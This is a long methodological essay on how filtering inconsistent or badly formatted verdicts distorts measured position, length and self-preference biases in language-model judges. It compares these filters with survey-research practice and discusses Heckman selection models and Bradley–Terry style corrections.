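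The filtered contrasts are imprecise, however. There were 109 products, and Llama was consistent on only about 30 of its own descriptions. Judging from the percentages, it chose the human text both times for about one of them. If it had done so for one more, its filtered win rate would have fallen by about three points, turning the +1.9 negative. And because the other judges' filtered rate was 94%, the filtered data could show a self-preference of at most 6 points.

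Żatuchin concludes that removing order-driven items leaves the own-model contrast unchanged, since the mean moved only from −2.6 to −2.5 points. The mean barely moved because large changes in individual rows cancelled out. The contrast rose by 21.4 points for Llama but fell by 11.9 for Mixtral and by about 9 for the two GPT-4 rows combined. With a different set of four rows, the mean might have changed a great deal.

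### Which contrast answers which question

A seller who uses Llama to write product descriptions may want to know how the descriptions will fare if the customer's assistant is also Llama. The contrast on all trials shows that, if the order is random, Llama will choose them about 20 points less often than the other judges would. The filtered contrast would mislead this seller because it leaves out trials where position decided the choice, and a real assistant still makes a choice in those cases.

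The filtered comparison is more relevant to whether Llama and the other judges have the same taste, but it uses about 30 products for Llama and about 80 for a typical other judge. Llama's judgments were consistent only where its preference outweighed a strong position effect, so its 30 products may be those whose two descriptions differ most obviously. If so, the judges' near agreement on consistent pairs might not extend to the inconsistent ones.

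Neither contrast isolates self-preference, because a single row also reflects how Llama treats text in general. The own-model premium is better suited to this because it adjusts for Llama's general habits, which also affect its verdicts on the other four models' text. The adjustment is imperfect because position bias shrinks a preference toward 50% proportionally, not by a fixed number of points. Żatuchin therefore repeated the analysis in log-odds, which suit proportional shrinkage better, and again found no significant premium (p = 0.27). Żatuchin recommends that future studies record the position of each choice and model the shrinkage instead of removing the affected items.

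### Dropping invalid answers from the same data

The win rates in both papers exclude trials in which the judge made no valid choice. Żatuchin found three runs of one cell, GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries, that used the same prompts but had very different numbers of invalid answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported figures, assuming 500 trials per run.

| Invalid answers | Win rate for the model's text | Choices of the model's text | Choices of the human text |
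|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54% | About 258 | About 220 |
| 94 | 66% | About 268 | About 138 |
| 142 (the published run) | 70% | About 251 | About 107 |

Choices of the model's text hardly changed in number, while choices of the human text fell by half. The invalid answers seem to have replaced mostly choices of the human text, so dropping them made the preference for model-written text look stronger. If the 142 invalid answers in the published run had split evenly, the model's win rate would have been 64% instead of 70%.

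Other things may have changed between the runs too. Two runs of the cell on the same day had first-choice rates of 11% and 49%, so the judge's position bias was also unstable. The three runs therefore don't isolate the effect of dropping invalid answers, but they are a good reason to report how many answers were invalid.

### A format filter that hid a position bias

Filtering enlarged most preferences in the AI-AI bias data, but *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) describes a filter that concealed one. In that study of multiple-choice questions about long videos, one model produces eight candidate answers, and a second model, the verifier, looks at frames from the video and picks an option.

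The study measures first-option bias as the percentage of questions on which the verifier picks option A, minus the percentage on which A is correct. The weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, sometimes put the word "Answer" before its chosen letter, as requested, and sometimes gave only the letter. Both forms are complete and unambiguous. Keeping only replies in the requested format would remove 22% to 63% of them, depending on the test and the number of frames.

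The table shows the first-option bias in four of the eight settings. The paper does not report its estimates for the retained replies, pending independent verification, so the last column is calculated from its other figures.

| Test and number of frames | Share removed | All replies | Removed replies | Retained replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema, 16 | 63% | +4.4 points | +6.7 points | +0.5 points |
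| EgoSchema, 48 | 54% | +8.0 points | +13.8 points | +1.3 points |
| Video-Holmes, 24 | 32% | +4.0 points | +13.4 points | −0.5 points |
| MLVU-Test, 24 | 39% | +8.6 points | +27.9 points | −3.9 points |

The bias was statistically significant among the removed replies in all eight settings, but not among the retained replies in any of them. On MLVU-Test with 24 frames, the filter reversed the sign, leaving a slight bias against the first option that just missed significance (p = 0.0501).

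Several checks count against the possibility that the removed questions were just different from the retained ones. Option A was correct about equally often in both groups. The groups were also similarly difficult, except on MLVU-Test, where the removed questions were somewhat harder. A stronger verifier, InternVL3-38B, showed almost no first-option bias on the MLVU-Test questions that the filter removed for Phi-3.5-Vision. Some questions were answered with a bare letter at one frame count and in the requested format at another. On these questions, the bias toward option A was higher in the bare-letter answers, by 25 points on MLVU-Test and 18 points on Video-Holmes.

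Someone who compared only the questions would have found little difference between the two groups and might have assumed that the filter was harmless. Zarei and colleagues found that inconsistent pairs of summaries are barely more similar than consistent ones, but this doesn't show that filtering is harmless either. They compared the summaries, and the distortion depends on which way the judge leans.

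The filter would also have raised accuracy on MLVU-Test with 24 frames from 64.9% to 71.5%, because the bare-letter answers it removed were less often right. An analyst who wanted a cleaner set of answers would therefore have had good reason to use it, but would then have found no significant first-option bias, even though the verifier was biased.

This filter selected replies by format. Each question appeared with its options in only one order, so there were no swap pairs. The closest parallel is therefore measuring position bias after a consistency filter. The parallel with length bias is weaker. Under forced choice, a consistency filter cannot reverse the overall sign of length bias, whereas the format filter could reverse the sign of the measured bias because bare-letter replies need not split evenly between option A and the other options.

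### A balancing step that could create a length bias

*JudgeSense* reports a selection problem in building its benchmark, part of which consists of MT-Bench answer pairs with human votes. Annotators preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge could score well by always picking the longer one. To prevent this, the team removed pairs in which the longer answer had won until such pairs made up exactly half of the set.

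An early version removed pairs based on the size of the human majority. This balanced length but left the two groups unequal in difficulty. The votes were unanimous for 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other, and the average vote-margin ratio, which measures how decisive the votes were, was 0.567 and 0.745, respectively. *JudgeSense* warns that differences in how well a judge handles close calls would then look like length bias.

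For example, suppose a judge ignores length and agrees with 90% of unanimous votes and 60% of split ones. It would agree with the annotators on 64.8% of pairs in the first group and 76.2% in the second. The longer answer won in one group and the shorter answer in the other, so an analyst might attribute the 11-point gap in accuracy to length.

The team fixed the problem by matching the groups on vote margin and number of votes as well as length. The final version has 130 pairs, and each group contains 49 unanimous ones. The team had to discard 102 pairs to keep the groups exactly balanced.

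Another filter in the same benchmark shows that the order of selection can also matter. Some answers appeared in several pairs with contradictory labels, and the team removed pairs until no conflicts remained. They kept the most contested pairs first, which left 130 pairs, 75.4% of them unanimous. Keeping the pairs with the strongest majorities first would have left 106 pairs, 90.6% of them unanimous. That set would also have satisfied the rule, but it would be an easier test.

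These figures describe the pairs and do not measure any judge's length bias, so they show only that a spurious bias could arise. A consistency filter could have the same effect if a judge is more often consistent when the longer answer is better, because the filter would then keep more of the difficult pairs from that group than from the group where the shorter answer is better.

### A stability threshold, reported with and without

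*JudgeSense* also applies a kind of consistency filter to whole judges and publishes the results with and without it. Its main measure is how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of the prompt, minus how often it does so when the prompt is repeated. A negative number means that rewording reduces agreement. The main analysis leaves out a judge's result on a task if the judge gave the same verdict on fewer than 90% of repeated prompts, which removes 11 of 98 results.

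| Task | Average cost of rewording, unstable results dropped | Average cost, all results |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | −0.158 |
| Factuality | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Preference | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | −0.034 | −0.039 |

The threshold enlarges the effect on coherence by about 15% and shrinks the effect on relevance by about the same proportion. The paper points out that this favors its headline result, since the effect on coherence is the largest. The main conclusions hold with or without the threshold.

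Most of the change on coherence comes from six judges that the threshold excludes. Rewording changed their agreement by −0.084 on average, less than half the change for the other nineteen. *JudgeSense* argues that such low figures are uninformative, because a judge that already contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose. This is a good reason not to call those six judges robust, but the average of −0.181 then describes only the nineteen more stable judges. Someone choosing among all 25 would need both figures.

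### Less position skew after a swap filter

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) includes a swap filter in the judging process. The system compares two programs written for the same task. It generates a list of criteria and asks a judge which program is better on each, with ties allowed. It then repeats the comparison with the programs in the opposite order and drops every criterion on which the verdict changes. A final judge uses the remaining verdicts to choose the overall winner.

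Before filtering, the program in first position won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and the one in second position won 31.5%, a skew of 12.9 points. After filtering, the figures were 40.3% and 42.0%, a skew of −1.7 points. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the filter reduces position bias.

As with any consistency filter, most of the reduction in skew follows from the filter's definition. A judge that never reads the programs and picks the first position at random 70% of the time would choose the originally first program in both orders with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the other program in both orders with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Keeping only these consistent verdicts reduces the skew from 40 points to zero, even though none of them depends on the programs' quality.

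The skew after filtering therefore shows whether the judge consistently preferred the programs that happened to come first, but not whether its verdicts are sound. Human voters preferred the first program in 45.0% of comparisons and the second in 43.4%, so neither position had clearly better programs. Almost any judge would probably have a filtered skew close to zero.

The filter also removed very different shares of each kind of verdict. The paper's text reports 25,464 removals, but its counts before and after filtering imply 19,666. Depending on which total is right, the filter removed 33% to 40% of the verdicts for the first program but only 2% to 12% of those for the second. It also removed about half of the ties. The remaining evidence therefore looked more decisive, with 82.3% of verdicts naming a winner, up from 75.9%.

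Agreement with human preferences is a better test, because the filter does not improve it by definition. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 64.6% when Li and colleagues added the filter. The system still chose an outcome for all 3,785 comparisons, so the gain did not come from skipping difficult ones. But one percentage point is only about 38 comparisons. The standard error of the gain would be about 0.5 points if adding the filter changed whether the outcome was correct in 10% of comparisons, and about 0.7 points if it did so in 20%.

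The filtered system also had more information, because it used two verdicts on each criterion and the unfiltered system used one. Some of the gain could come from the second verdict rather than from dropping the criteria on which the two disagreed. Giving the final judge both verdicts on every criterion would separate these explanations. Testing whether the filter affects length bias would also require knowing how often the longer program won before and after filtering, which cannot be determined from the skew or the accuracy.

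## What experiments on human respondents show about deleting inconsistent answers

Long before anyone used language models as judges, survey researchers analyzed surveys with and without inconsistent respondents, and ran randomized experiments in which dropping people changed the estimated effect. Their results apply to language model judges only by analogy.

### Choice experiments and tests of rationality

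In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between described options, such as a fast, expensive route and a slow, cheap one. Analysts use the choices to estimate how much each property matters, often as an amount of money, such as what people would pay to save an hour of travel. The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the option they value more, but that each choice also contains a random error.

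Many of these surveys test whether people answer sensibly. A dominance test offers two options, one of which is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Another test repeats an earlier question. Researchers often exclude people who fail. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, for example, excluded the 19.8% of its sample who picked the worse of two walking programs. In *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (2018), Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues reviewed 112 health studies from 2015. Of the 28 that used a dominance test, 46% excluded participants because of it.

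Researchers had been deleting answers from people who seemed to prefer less of a good thing, or who chose by one property, such as price, regardless of the others. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, urged caution. They argued that some of these answers, though not necessarily all, reflect valid preferences, so deleting them can bias the sample and make the estimates less precise.

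An answer that looks irrational can have a sensible reason. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, had people think aloud while choosing, and found that some who failed the rationality tests gave sensible reasons for their choices. Someone who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics, for instance, may assume that a higher price means better care. Other failures are harder to interpret. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) describes a training task in which 54% of respondents chose a device that had risks and no benefits. Of 170 people who received feedback pointing this out, 71% still chose a device.

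Some people fail dominance tests by mistake. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose the worse option, and one of them gave "costs less" as the reason for picking the more expensive program. But the standard model already allows for mistakes. Tervonen and colleagues calculated how many people should fail each dominance test through random error alone. Of the 14 tests they could analyze, seven had fewer failures than predicted, five had about as many, and two had more.

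A single test is also a poor way to identify unreliable people. In *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) examined a survey of 296 travelers in South Yorkshire that repeated two questions. 14.2% of respondents changed their answer to one question and 5.4% changed their answer to the other. Only four people changed both, compared with the two or so expected if the changes were unrelated. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas also conclude, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, that such tests are unreliable for screening.

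### Estimates with and without inconsistent respondents

Hess and colleagues also analyzed a Danish survey in which 2,197 people each made up to eight choices between a faster route and a cheaper one. They called a person inconsistent if that person paid one rate for saved time but refused a lower rate in another choice. This was true of 53.6% of the sample.

| Respondents included | Number | Estimated value of an hour saved, in Danish kroner |
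|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.92 |
| Consistent only | 1,019 | 28.14 |
| Inconsistent only | 1,178 | 47.97 |
| Everyone except those who always chose the cheaper route | 1,848 | 56.12 |
| Everyone except those who always chose the faster route | 2,072 | 28.32 |
| Consistent, without those who always chose the cheaper or the faster route | 545 | 37.15 |

Deleting the inconsistent respondents lowers the estimate by 26%, mainly because people who always choose the cheaper route refuse every price and so cannot contradict themselves. People who always choose the faster route cannot contradict themselves either. The two groups make up 22% of the full sample but 47% of the consistent respondents, and 349 people always chose the cheaper route, compared with 125 who always chose the faster one. Removing both groups brings the estimate for consistent respondents back up to 37.15, although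 Hess and colleagues call its closeness to the original figure a coincidence.

A swap filter likewise favors strong preferences, so the estimate moves toward whichever side has more of them.

Hess and colleagues thought the Danish results favored deletion because the model fit the remaining choices much better. Their measure of fit rose from 0.04 for the full sample to 0.21 for the last group in the table. But better fit is weak evidence that deletion makes the estimate more accurate, since removing people whose choices the model fits poorly will improve the fit either way. Hess and colleagues warned that aggressive cleaning selects people by the preferences they express, which can bias the estimates.

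The definition of inconsistency can determine which way deletion moves the estimate. Colombo, Glenk and Rocamora-Montiel (2016), in *Analysis of choice inconsistencies in online choice experiments*, asked 201 people in Andalusia to choose between policies for organic olive farming. They then asked the most each person would pay for the best possible policy, and labeled a choice inconsistent if it cost more than that. This rule labeled 24% of choices inconsistent. Colombo and colleagues argue that such choices inflate estimates of willingness to pay. However, the rule can only remove choices that cost more than the stated limit, so deletion would tend to lower the estimate even if the choices were sincere and the stated limits were too low. A swap filter under forced choice is not one-sided in this way.

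Many studies have found that deleting inconsistent answers makes little difference. Ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed checked whether deletion affected their results, and none found that the results were sensitive to it. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a survey of 161 Australians, 9% failed a test like the dominance test and 23% answered a repeated question inconsistently. Deleting the first group did not change the estimates, and deleting the second did not change the relative sizes of the estimates.

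These results are less reassuring for judges because dominance tests usually remove few people, whereas swap filters commonly remove a quarter of the pairs or more. Of the 14 studies that gave Tervonen and colleagues their data, only one had a dominance-test failure rate above 10%.

Choice experiments also often report ratios. The value of an hour, for example, is the effect of time divided by the effect of cost, so it stays the same if deleting noisy answers doubles both. A win rate for long answers is not divided by another effect, so a filter that doubles the effect of length raises the win rate.

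### Dropping subjects after a treatment

In a randomized experiment, researchers often include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether subjects noticed or understood the treatment. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped subjects who failed such a check or a similar one. Randomization makes the treatment groups comparable, but dropping these subjects may undo that if the treatment influences who passes.

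Aronow and colleagues prove with an example that equal failure rates do not solve the problem. In the example, three types of people are equally common, and the treatment does not affect anyone's outcome.

| Type | Outcome under either treatment | Passes after treatment 1 | Passes after treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Two thirds of people pass after either treatment. But those who pass after treatment 1 are types B and C, whose average outcome is 0, while those who pass after treatment 2 are types A and C, whose average is 0.5. Dropping the people who fail therefore makes the treatments appear to differ greatly in their effect when they don't differ at all.

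Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment on public support for using nuclear weapons, this time keeping everyone's answers. Subjects read about a planned strike on a terrorist laboratory. A nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while a conventional one had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the subject's group. To pass the check, subjects had to say how much more effective nuclear weapons would be. Some in the 70% group failed because they called the advantage large, when the correct answer was "moderately" more effective.

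The original study dropped people who failed and found clear majority support for a nuclear strike only in the 45% group. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, the 70% and 45% groups were practically indistinguishable. Dropping subjects had understated public willingness to use nuclear weapons because it removed people who saw a moderate advantage as a large one. Failure rates were similar in the 90% and 45% groups (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% and 63.7% of the failures, respectively.

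In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of the 75 dropped cases on this basis.

In one experiment, subjects read a short biography of a state judge, and half also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among subjects who placed themselves close to the judge's political views, however, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. Looking only at this subgroup reversed the sign of the estimate because the information had made the judge seem more conservative, so the subjects who felt close to her were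 more conservative in the treated group than in the control group.

They also reanalyzed a laboratory experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which citizens contributed to a shared fund and an authority could penalize those who did not. Citizens could then help or hinder the authority. The experiment varied whether the authority earned a salary or a share of the penalties, and how much the citizens knew about one another's actions. The original analysis left out groups in which the authority had targeted someone who did contribute, even though the treatments could affect whether the authority did this.

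| Effect on support for the authority | All cases | After dropping cases |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty-based pay instead of salary, full information | −1.055 | −0.657 |
| Penalty-based pay instead of salary, limited information | −0.368 | −0.789 |
| Limited instead of full information, salary | −0.575 | −0.742 |
| Limited instead of full information, penalty-based pay | +0.112 | −0.874 |

Dropping cases made one effect smaller and two larger, and changed the sign of the fourth. The estimates have standard errors of 0.35 to 0.57, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that dropping problematic cases simply makes real effects clearer.

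### Noise and early screening

There is a good argument for removing inattentive respondents. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a paper on accounting experiments, notes that some researchers recommend it because it increases statistical power. If a treatment raises support by 10 points among attentive people, but 20% of the sample answers at random, the estimated effect is only 8 points. Dropping exactly those 20% would bring the estimate back to 10 points. Defenders of consistency filtering can make the same argument for dropping verdicts that depend only on position.

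The argument holds only if the check removes random answers and nothing else. In the nuclear weapons experiment, many people failed the check because what they read had led them to a different view of the facts, not because they answered at random. That different view was part of the treatment's effect.

Aronow et al. and Montgomery et al. both recommend checking attention before the treatment instead. The treatment cannot influence a check that comes first, so the groups remain comparable. But the result then describes only people who pass, who may differ from everyone else.

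A study of length bias could do the same if it creates the length difference itself. The researchers would show the judge two answers of equal length in both orders and keep the pairs it judged consistently. They would then pad a randomly chosen answer in each pair and count every verdict on the padded versions. This is impossible with naturally occurring answers, because they have no earlier version without the length difference.

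Screening early can still miss much of the bias. In the earlier example of ten pairs, the judge is consistent on four before length has any effect. Adding the length bias reverses the judge's latent preference on two of the other six pairs but on none of these four. A study limited to the four would correctly find no reversals among them, but would miss both of the reversals that length caused.

### How far the comparison with judges holds

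Filtering out inconsistent verdicts is like dropping subjects after a treatment when the feature under study can change whether a verdict is consistent, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' citation tests. Even if the filter kept the same share of pairs under each condition, it could still bias the estimate by removing different kinds of pairs.

However, judges are easier to retest than people because repeat questions are cheap and judges do not remember their earlier answers. People learn, get tired and react to being questioned. When Colombo and colleagues pointed out people's inconsistent choices and invited them to reconsider, they corrected 42% of those choices. *Guidance or Misdirection?* cites research showing that instructions and practice tasks can also shift people's stated preferences.

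Repeated questioning also helps with a problem that Aronow and colleagues could not solve. Researchers who drop subjects may want the effect among people who would pass the check under every treatment, but they can't identify those people because each person receives only one treatment. A judge can compare the same two answers with the first one padded and then with the second one padded, in both orders each time. These four calls per pair show which pairs get consistent verdicts in both versions. Among those pairs, length decided the outcome wherever the padded answer won in both versions. Randomness in the verdicts would make the result less clear, and the result would still leave out pairs on which position outweighed length.

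Another difference is that a swap filter removes individual items, while deleting a respondent removes all of that person's answers and may leave the sample less representative of the population. The judge stays in the study when a swap pair is deleted, and the analyst still has both answers, their lengths and both verdicts. The threshold in *JudgeSense* is closer to deleting respondents because it excludes a judge's entire result on a task.

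Montgomery and colleagues warn that selecting on behavior after treatment can bias an estimate in any direction and by any amount. Under forced choice, however, the verdicts that a swap filter drops split evenly between the two answers, so dropping them cannot reverse the overall direction of a measured length bias, although it can still reverse a comparison between two prompts.

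## Statistical models that correct for selection or keep every verdict

Economists have a similar problem with wages. They observe wages only for people who work, and people are more likely to work when offered a high wage. Heckman (1977), in a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, treated the resulting bias as a specification error. A regression on the selected sample omits a variable, and an analyst who can estimate that variable can include it in the regression. Applied to a judge, the correction would estimate latent preference from the verdicts in consistent pairs and, for the other pairs, only the fact that they were inconsistent.

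### Heckman's correction

The method uses two equations. In the selection equation, case *i* enters the sample if *w<sub>i</sub>*γ + *u<sub>i</sub>* is above zero, where *w* contains the recorded variables that affect selection. In the wage example, this sum is the wage on offer minus the lowest wage the person would accept. In the outcome equation, the wage is *x<sub>i</sub>*β + ε<sub>i</sub>, where *x* contains the recorded variables that affect pay.

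The errors *u* and ε stand for everything the analyst did not measure, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ambition raises both pay and the chance of working, ρ is positive, and the people in the sample earn more than their recorded characteristics predict. SAS's *The QLIM Procedure* gives the expected outcome among selected cases:

E(*y* | selected) = *x*β + ρσλ(*w*γ), where λ(*v*) = φ(*v*)/Φ(*v*)

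Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The function λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of *u* among selected cases with a given value of *w*γ. It is 0.29 for cases with an 84% chance of selection, 0.80 at 50% and 1.53 at 16%. Cases that were selected despite a low chance of selection must have had a large *u*, and if ρ is not zero, their outcomes are unusual too.

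NYU Stern's *Econometrics I 19* describes the estimation in two steps. The analyst first fits a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution) to predict which cases enter the sample, and uses it to calculate λ for each case. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on *x* and λ among the selected cases, adjusting the standard errors because λ is an estimate. Fitting both equations at once by maximum likelihood is more efficient.

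A latent preference is a yes-or-no outcome, so modeling it requires the version of the selection model in Stata's *heckprobit*, where both equations are probit models and both errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the likelihood, a consistent pair that favors the longer answer contributes the probability that *x*β + *u*<sub>1</sub> and *w*γ + *u*<sub>2</sub> are both above zero. A consistent pair that favors the shorter answer contributes the probability that only *w*γ + *u*<sub>2</sub> is above zero. A dropped pair contributes only the probability of being dropped.

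### Why the model needs a variable that affects only retention

The running example shows what goes wrong without such a variable. It supplies two proportions, a retention rate of 42.2% and a filtered win rate of 73.2%, while the model has three unknowns, one for preference, one for retention and ρ. Every value of ρ fits perfectly:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Estimated latent preference for the longer answer |
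|---|---|
| Close to −1 | 88.7% |
| 0 | 73.2% |
| 0.37 | 59.8% |
| Close to 1 | 30.9% |

The ends of this range match the worst cases, in which all 578 inconsistent pairs are assigned to one side, so the correction does not narrow the range. Adding variables such as length to both equations produces a single estimate, but that estimate depends on assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. According to Stata, coefficients identified in this way have no structural interpretation, and at least one variable should appear only in the selection equation.

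Suppose that a second prompt template raises retention to 90% without changing any latent preference. If ρ were zero, the filtered win rate would stay at 73.2%. If it fell to 62%, shorter answers must win more often among the pairs that only the second template retains, which implies a positive ρ. Even without Heckman's model, 90% retention and a 62% win rate would place the latent preference between 55.8% and 65.8%, whichever answers win in the dropped pairs.

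Even with a suitable variable, the estimate of ρ can be very imprecise. In Stata's worked example, 59 of 95 households are selected, and income is in the selection equation but not the outcome equation. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, with a 95% interval from −0.999 to 0.96.

### Prompt layout as a candidate

Prompt layout meets half of the requirement, since moving the article changed retention by 18 to 22 points for three of the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested. For GPT-OSS-120b, retention changed by only 1.5 points, which is too little to be of much use.

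The other half is harder to defend. A judge that reads two summaries before the article may rely more on their general appearance, including their length, than one that has already read the article. Layout would then change the latent preference as well as retention, and the model would wrongly attribute that change to selection. An analyst could check for this by looking at pairs that are consistent in both layouts and finding any where the judge picks the longer summary in one layout and the shorter in the other. Finding none would be encouraging, but layout could still change preferences in the pairs that a filter drops.

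DeepSeek-V3.1 also favors opposite slots in the two layouts. Filtering may therefore remove different kinds of pairs from each, but the statistical model uses the same ρ for both.

Offering an "Equal" option might be a better candidate for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judge almost never used the option, but its share of first-slot verdicts rose from 75.6% to 84.5% with the article first. That looks like a change in the position effect rather than in its assessment of the summaries, although the percentages alone cannot confirm it.

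### Consistency is not the selection Heckman described

Even with a perfect variable, a deeper problem would remain, because filtering for consistency selects pairs in two directions. Consistency is calculated from the two verdicts, and a strong lean in either direction makes a pair consistent. In the wage example, selection works in only one direction, as a higher offer makes a person more likely to enter the sample.

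For example, a judge might compare pairs of answers to two kinds of question. Its lean toward the longer answer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.5 for one kind of question and −0.5 for the other. Each pair has the same lean in both orders, and the favored slot adds 1 point under one layout and 0.5 under another.

| | Questions where the judge tends to favor longer answers | Questions where it tends to favor shorter answers |
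|---|---|---|
| Latent preference for the longer answer | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Filtered win rate, strong position effect (37.5% retained) | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Filtered win rate, weak position effect (65.9% retained) | 75.9% | 24.1% |

As retention rises, the filtered win rate falls on questions where the judge favors longer answers and rises on the others. Correcting the first kind requires a positive ρ, and correcting the second requires an equally large negative one. A model with a single ρ can't do both, and if it estimates ρ as zero, it makes no correction. With the same number of pairs in each layout, it would then estimate the latent preference on the first kind of question at 78.2%. Fitting the two kinds separately would help, but the analyst would first have to know which way the judge leans on each, which is what the study is meant to find out.

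A more practical objection is that the analyst still has the verdicts that Heckman's model treats as missing. In the running example, the inconsistent pairs have 1,156 verdicts, but the model uses only the fact that each pair is missing. It therefore discards the 509-to-69 split between the first and second slots, which is the best available evidence about the position effect.

### When a selection model could still help

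The model makes more sense for someone who never had the verdicts. A team might release a dataset after consistency filtering and publish the lengths and sources of the dropped answers without the judge's choices. Even then, a user who knows that the judge had to pick a winner each time can recover the swap-averaged win rate by multiplying the filtered excess by the retention rate, for any group of pairs. Heckman's model would be useful only for going further and estimating latent preference. (Zarei and colleagues chose the opposite kind of release, publishing the judges' verdicts but not the articles or summaries.)

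Refusals are a better fit, because the judge gives no usable verdict. The analyst would still need something that changes how often the judge refuses without changing which answer it prefers.

Inverse probability weighting has most of the same limits. It gives more weight to retained pairs whose recorded features resemble those of the dropped pairs. This is like assuming that ρ is zero once those features are known, so the method needs no variable that affects only retention. But in the example above, all pairs of one kind share the same recorded features within a layout, and the lean that determines retention is not recorded. Weighting would therefore treat those pairs equally and return the filtered rate of 82.2% under the strong position effect. Like Heckman's model, weighting leaves out verdicts that the analyst already has.

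### Estimating position and length together

Keeping every verdict makes it easy to separate the effects of length and position in the running example. The judge picked the longer answer in 818 of 1,000 verdicts when it came first and in 378 of 1,000 when it came second. In log-odds, these rates are 1.50 and −0.50. Their average, 0.50, is the effect of length, and half their difference, 1.00, is the effect of position. Without a position effect, the longer answer would win 62.3% of the time, as conditional logit also estimates.

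This calculation works because it averages log-odds, while the swap-averaged win rate of 59.8% averages percentages. Unlike conditional logit, it does not need the errors in the two orders to be independent. It uses each order's win rate separately, and those rates are the same whether the errors are independent or shared. It does assume that the position effect is the same for every pair.

*OSCAR* extends this approach to many judges and many competing models. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every competitor has a score and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one beats the other. For judge *k* comparing answers from models *a* and *b*, with *a*'s answer in the first slot, Liu and colleagues write the log-odds of a first-slot win as:

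γ<sub>*k*</sub>(*s<sub>a</sub>* − *s<sub>b</sub>*) + β<sub>pos,*k*</sub> + β<sub>len,*k*</sub>*L* + β<sub>fam,*k*</sub>*F*

Each competing model has a score *s*. The judge's sensitivity, γ, measures how strongly a difference in score affects its verdicts. The next term is the judge's position effect. *L* is the log ratio of the two answers' lengths, in standard deviations. *F* is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The fit includes every verdict, along with the order in which the answers were shown.

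The model gives inconsistent verdicts less weight instead of deleting them. Suppose a judge picks the first slot in both orders. If its position effect is 1, this outcome is 18% less likely for two answers whose log-odds differ by 1 than for two equally good answers. The outcome is therefore some evidence that the answers are close. If the position effect is 4, the outcome is only 2% less likely, so it is almost no evidence about the answers. A consistency filter would give the pair zero weight in both cases.

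### What averaging does to a judge's apparent sensitivity

Averaging the two orders understates the length preference of a judge with a position effect, and Liu and colleagues prove that it understates the judge's sensitivity in the same way. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a model that omits position estimates a sensitivity of about γ(1 − *D*²), where γ is the judge's true sensitivity and *D* is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second.

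The reason is that a judge with a strong position effect almost always picks the same position, so a small difference in quality barely changes its verdicts. At equal quality, the judge picks the first answer with probability (1 + *D*)/2. The slope of the logistic curve at that point is the probability times its complement, or (1 − *D*²)/4. A judge without a position effect picks the first answer half the time, which gives a slope of 1/4. The position effect therefore multiplies the slope by 1 − *D*².

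A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and would seem to have 36% of its true sensitivity. The same factor applies to a length effect. In the running example, *D* is 0.46, so a length effect of 0.50 should shrink to about 0.39, which is close to the swap-averaged rate's log-odds of 0.40.

The error can be larger if the order is unbalanced. In one calculation in the paper, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1 sees the better answer first in 40% of comparisons. Omitting position from the model gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.528.

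Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of 990 questions judged by 18 models. They estimated the position effects and the competitors' scores on 594 questions, and each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the position effect. For the 15 judges with usable ratios, the observed shrinkage closely matched 1 − *D*², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the model included position. In a separate comparison, averaging matched orders reduced Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to 54% of its adjusted value, while the median judge kept 93%.

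This is good evidence that position effects carry over to new questions and distort sensitivity as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence that the adjusted sensitivities are correct, because nobody knows the true values. The test also left out DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the judge that almost always picks the first slot, because its adjusted sensitivity was zero.

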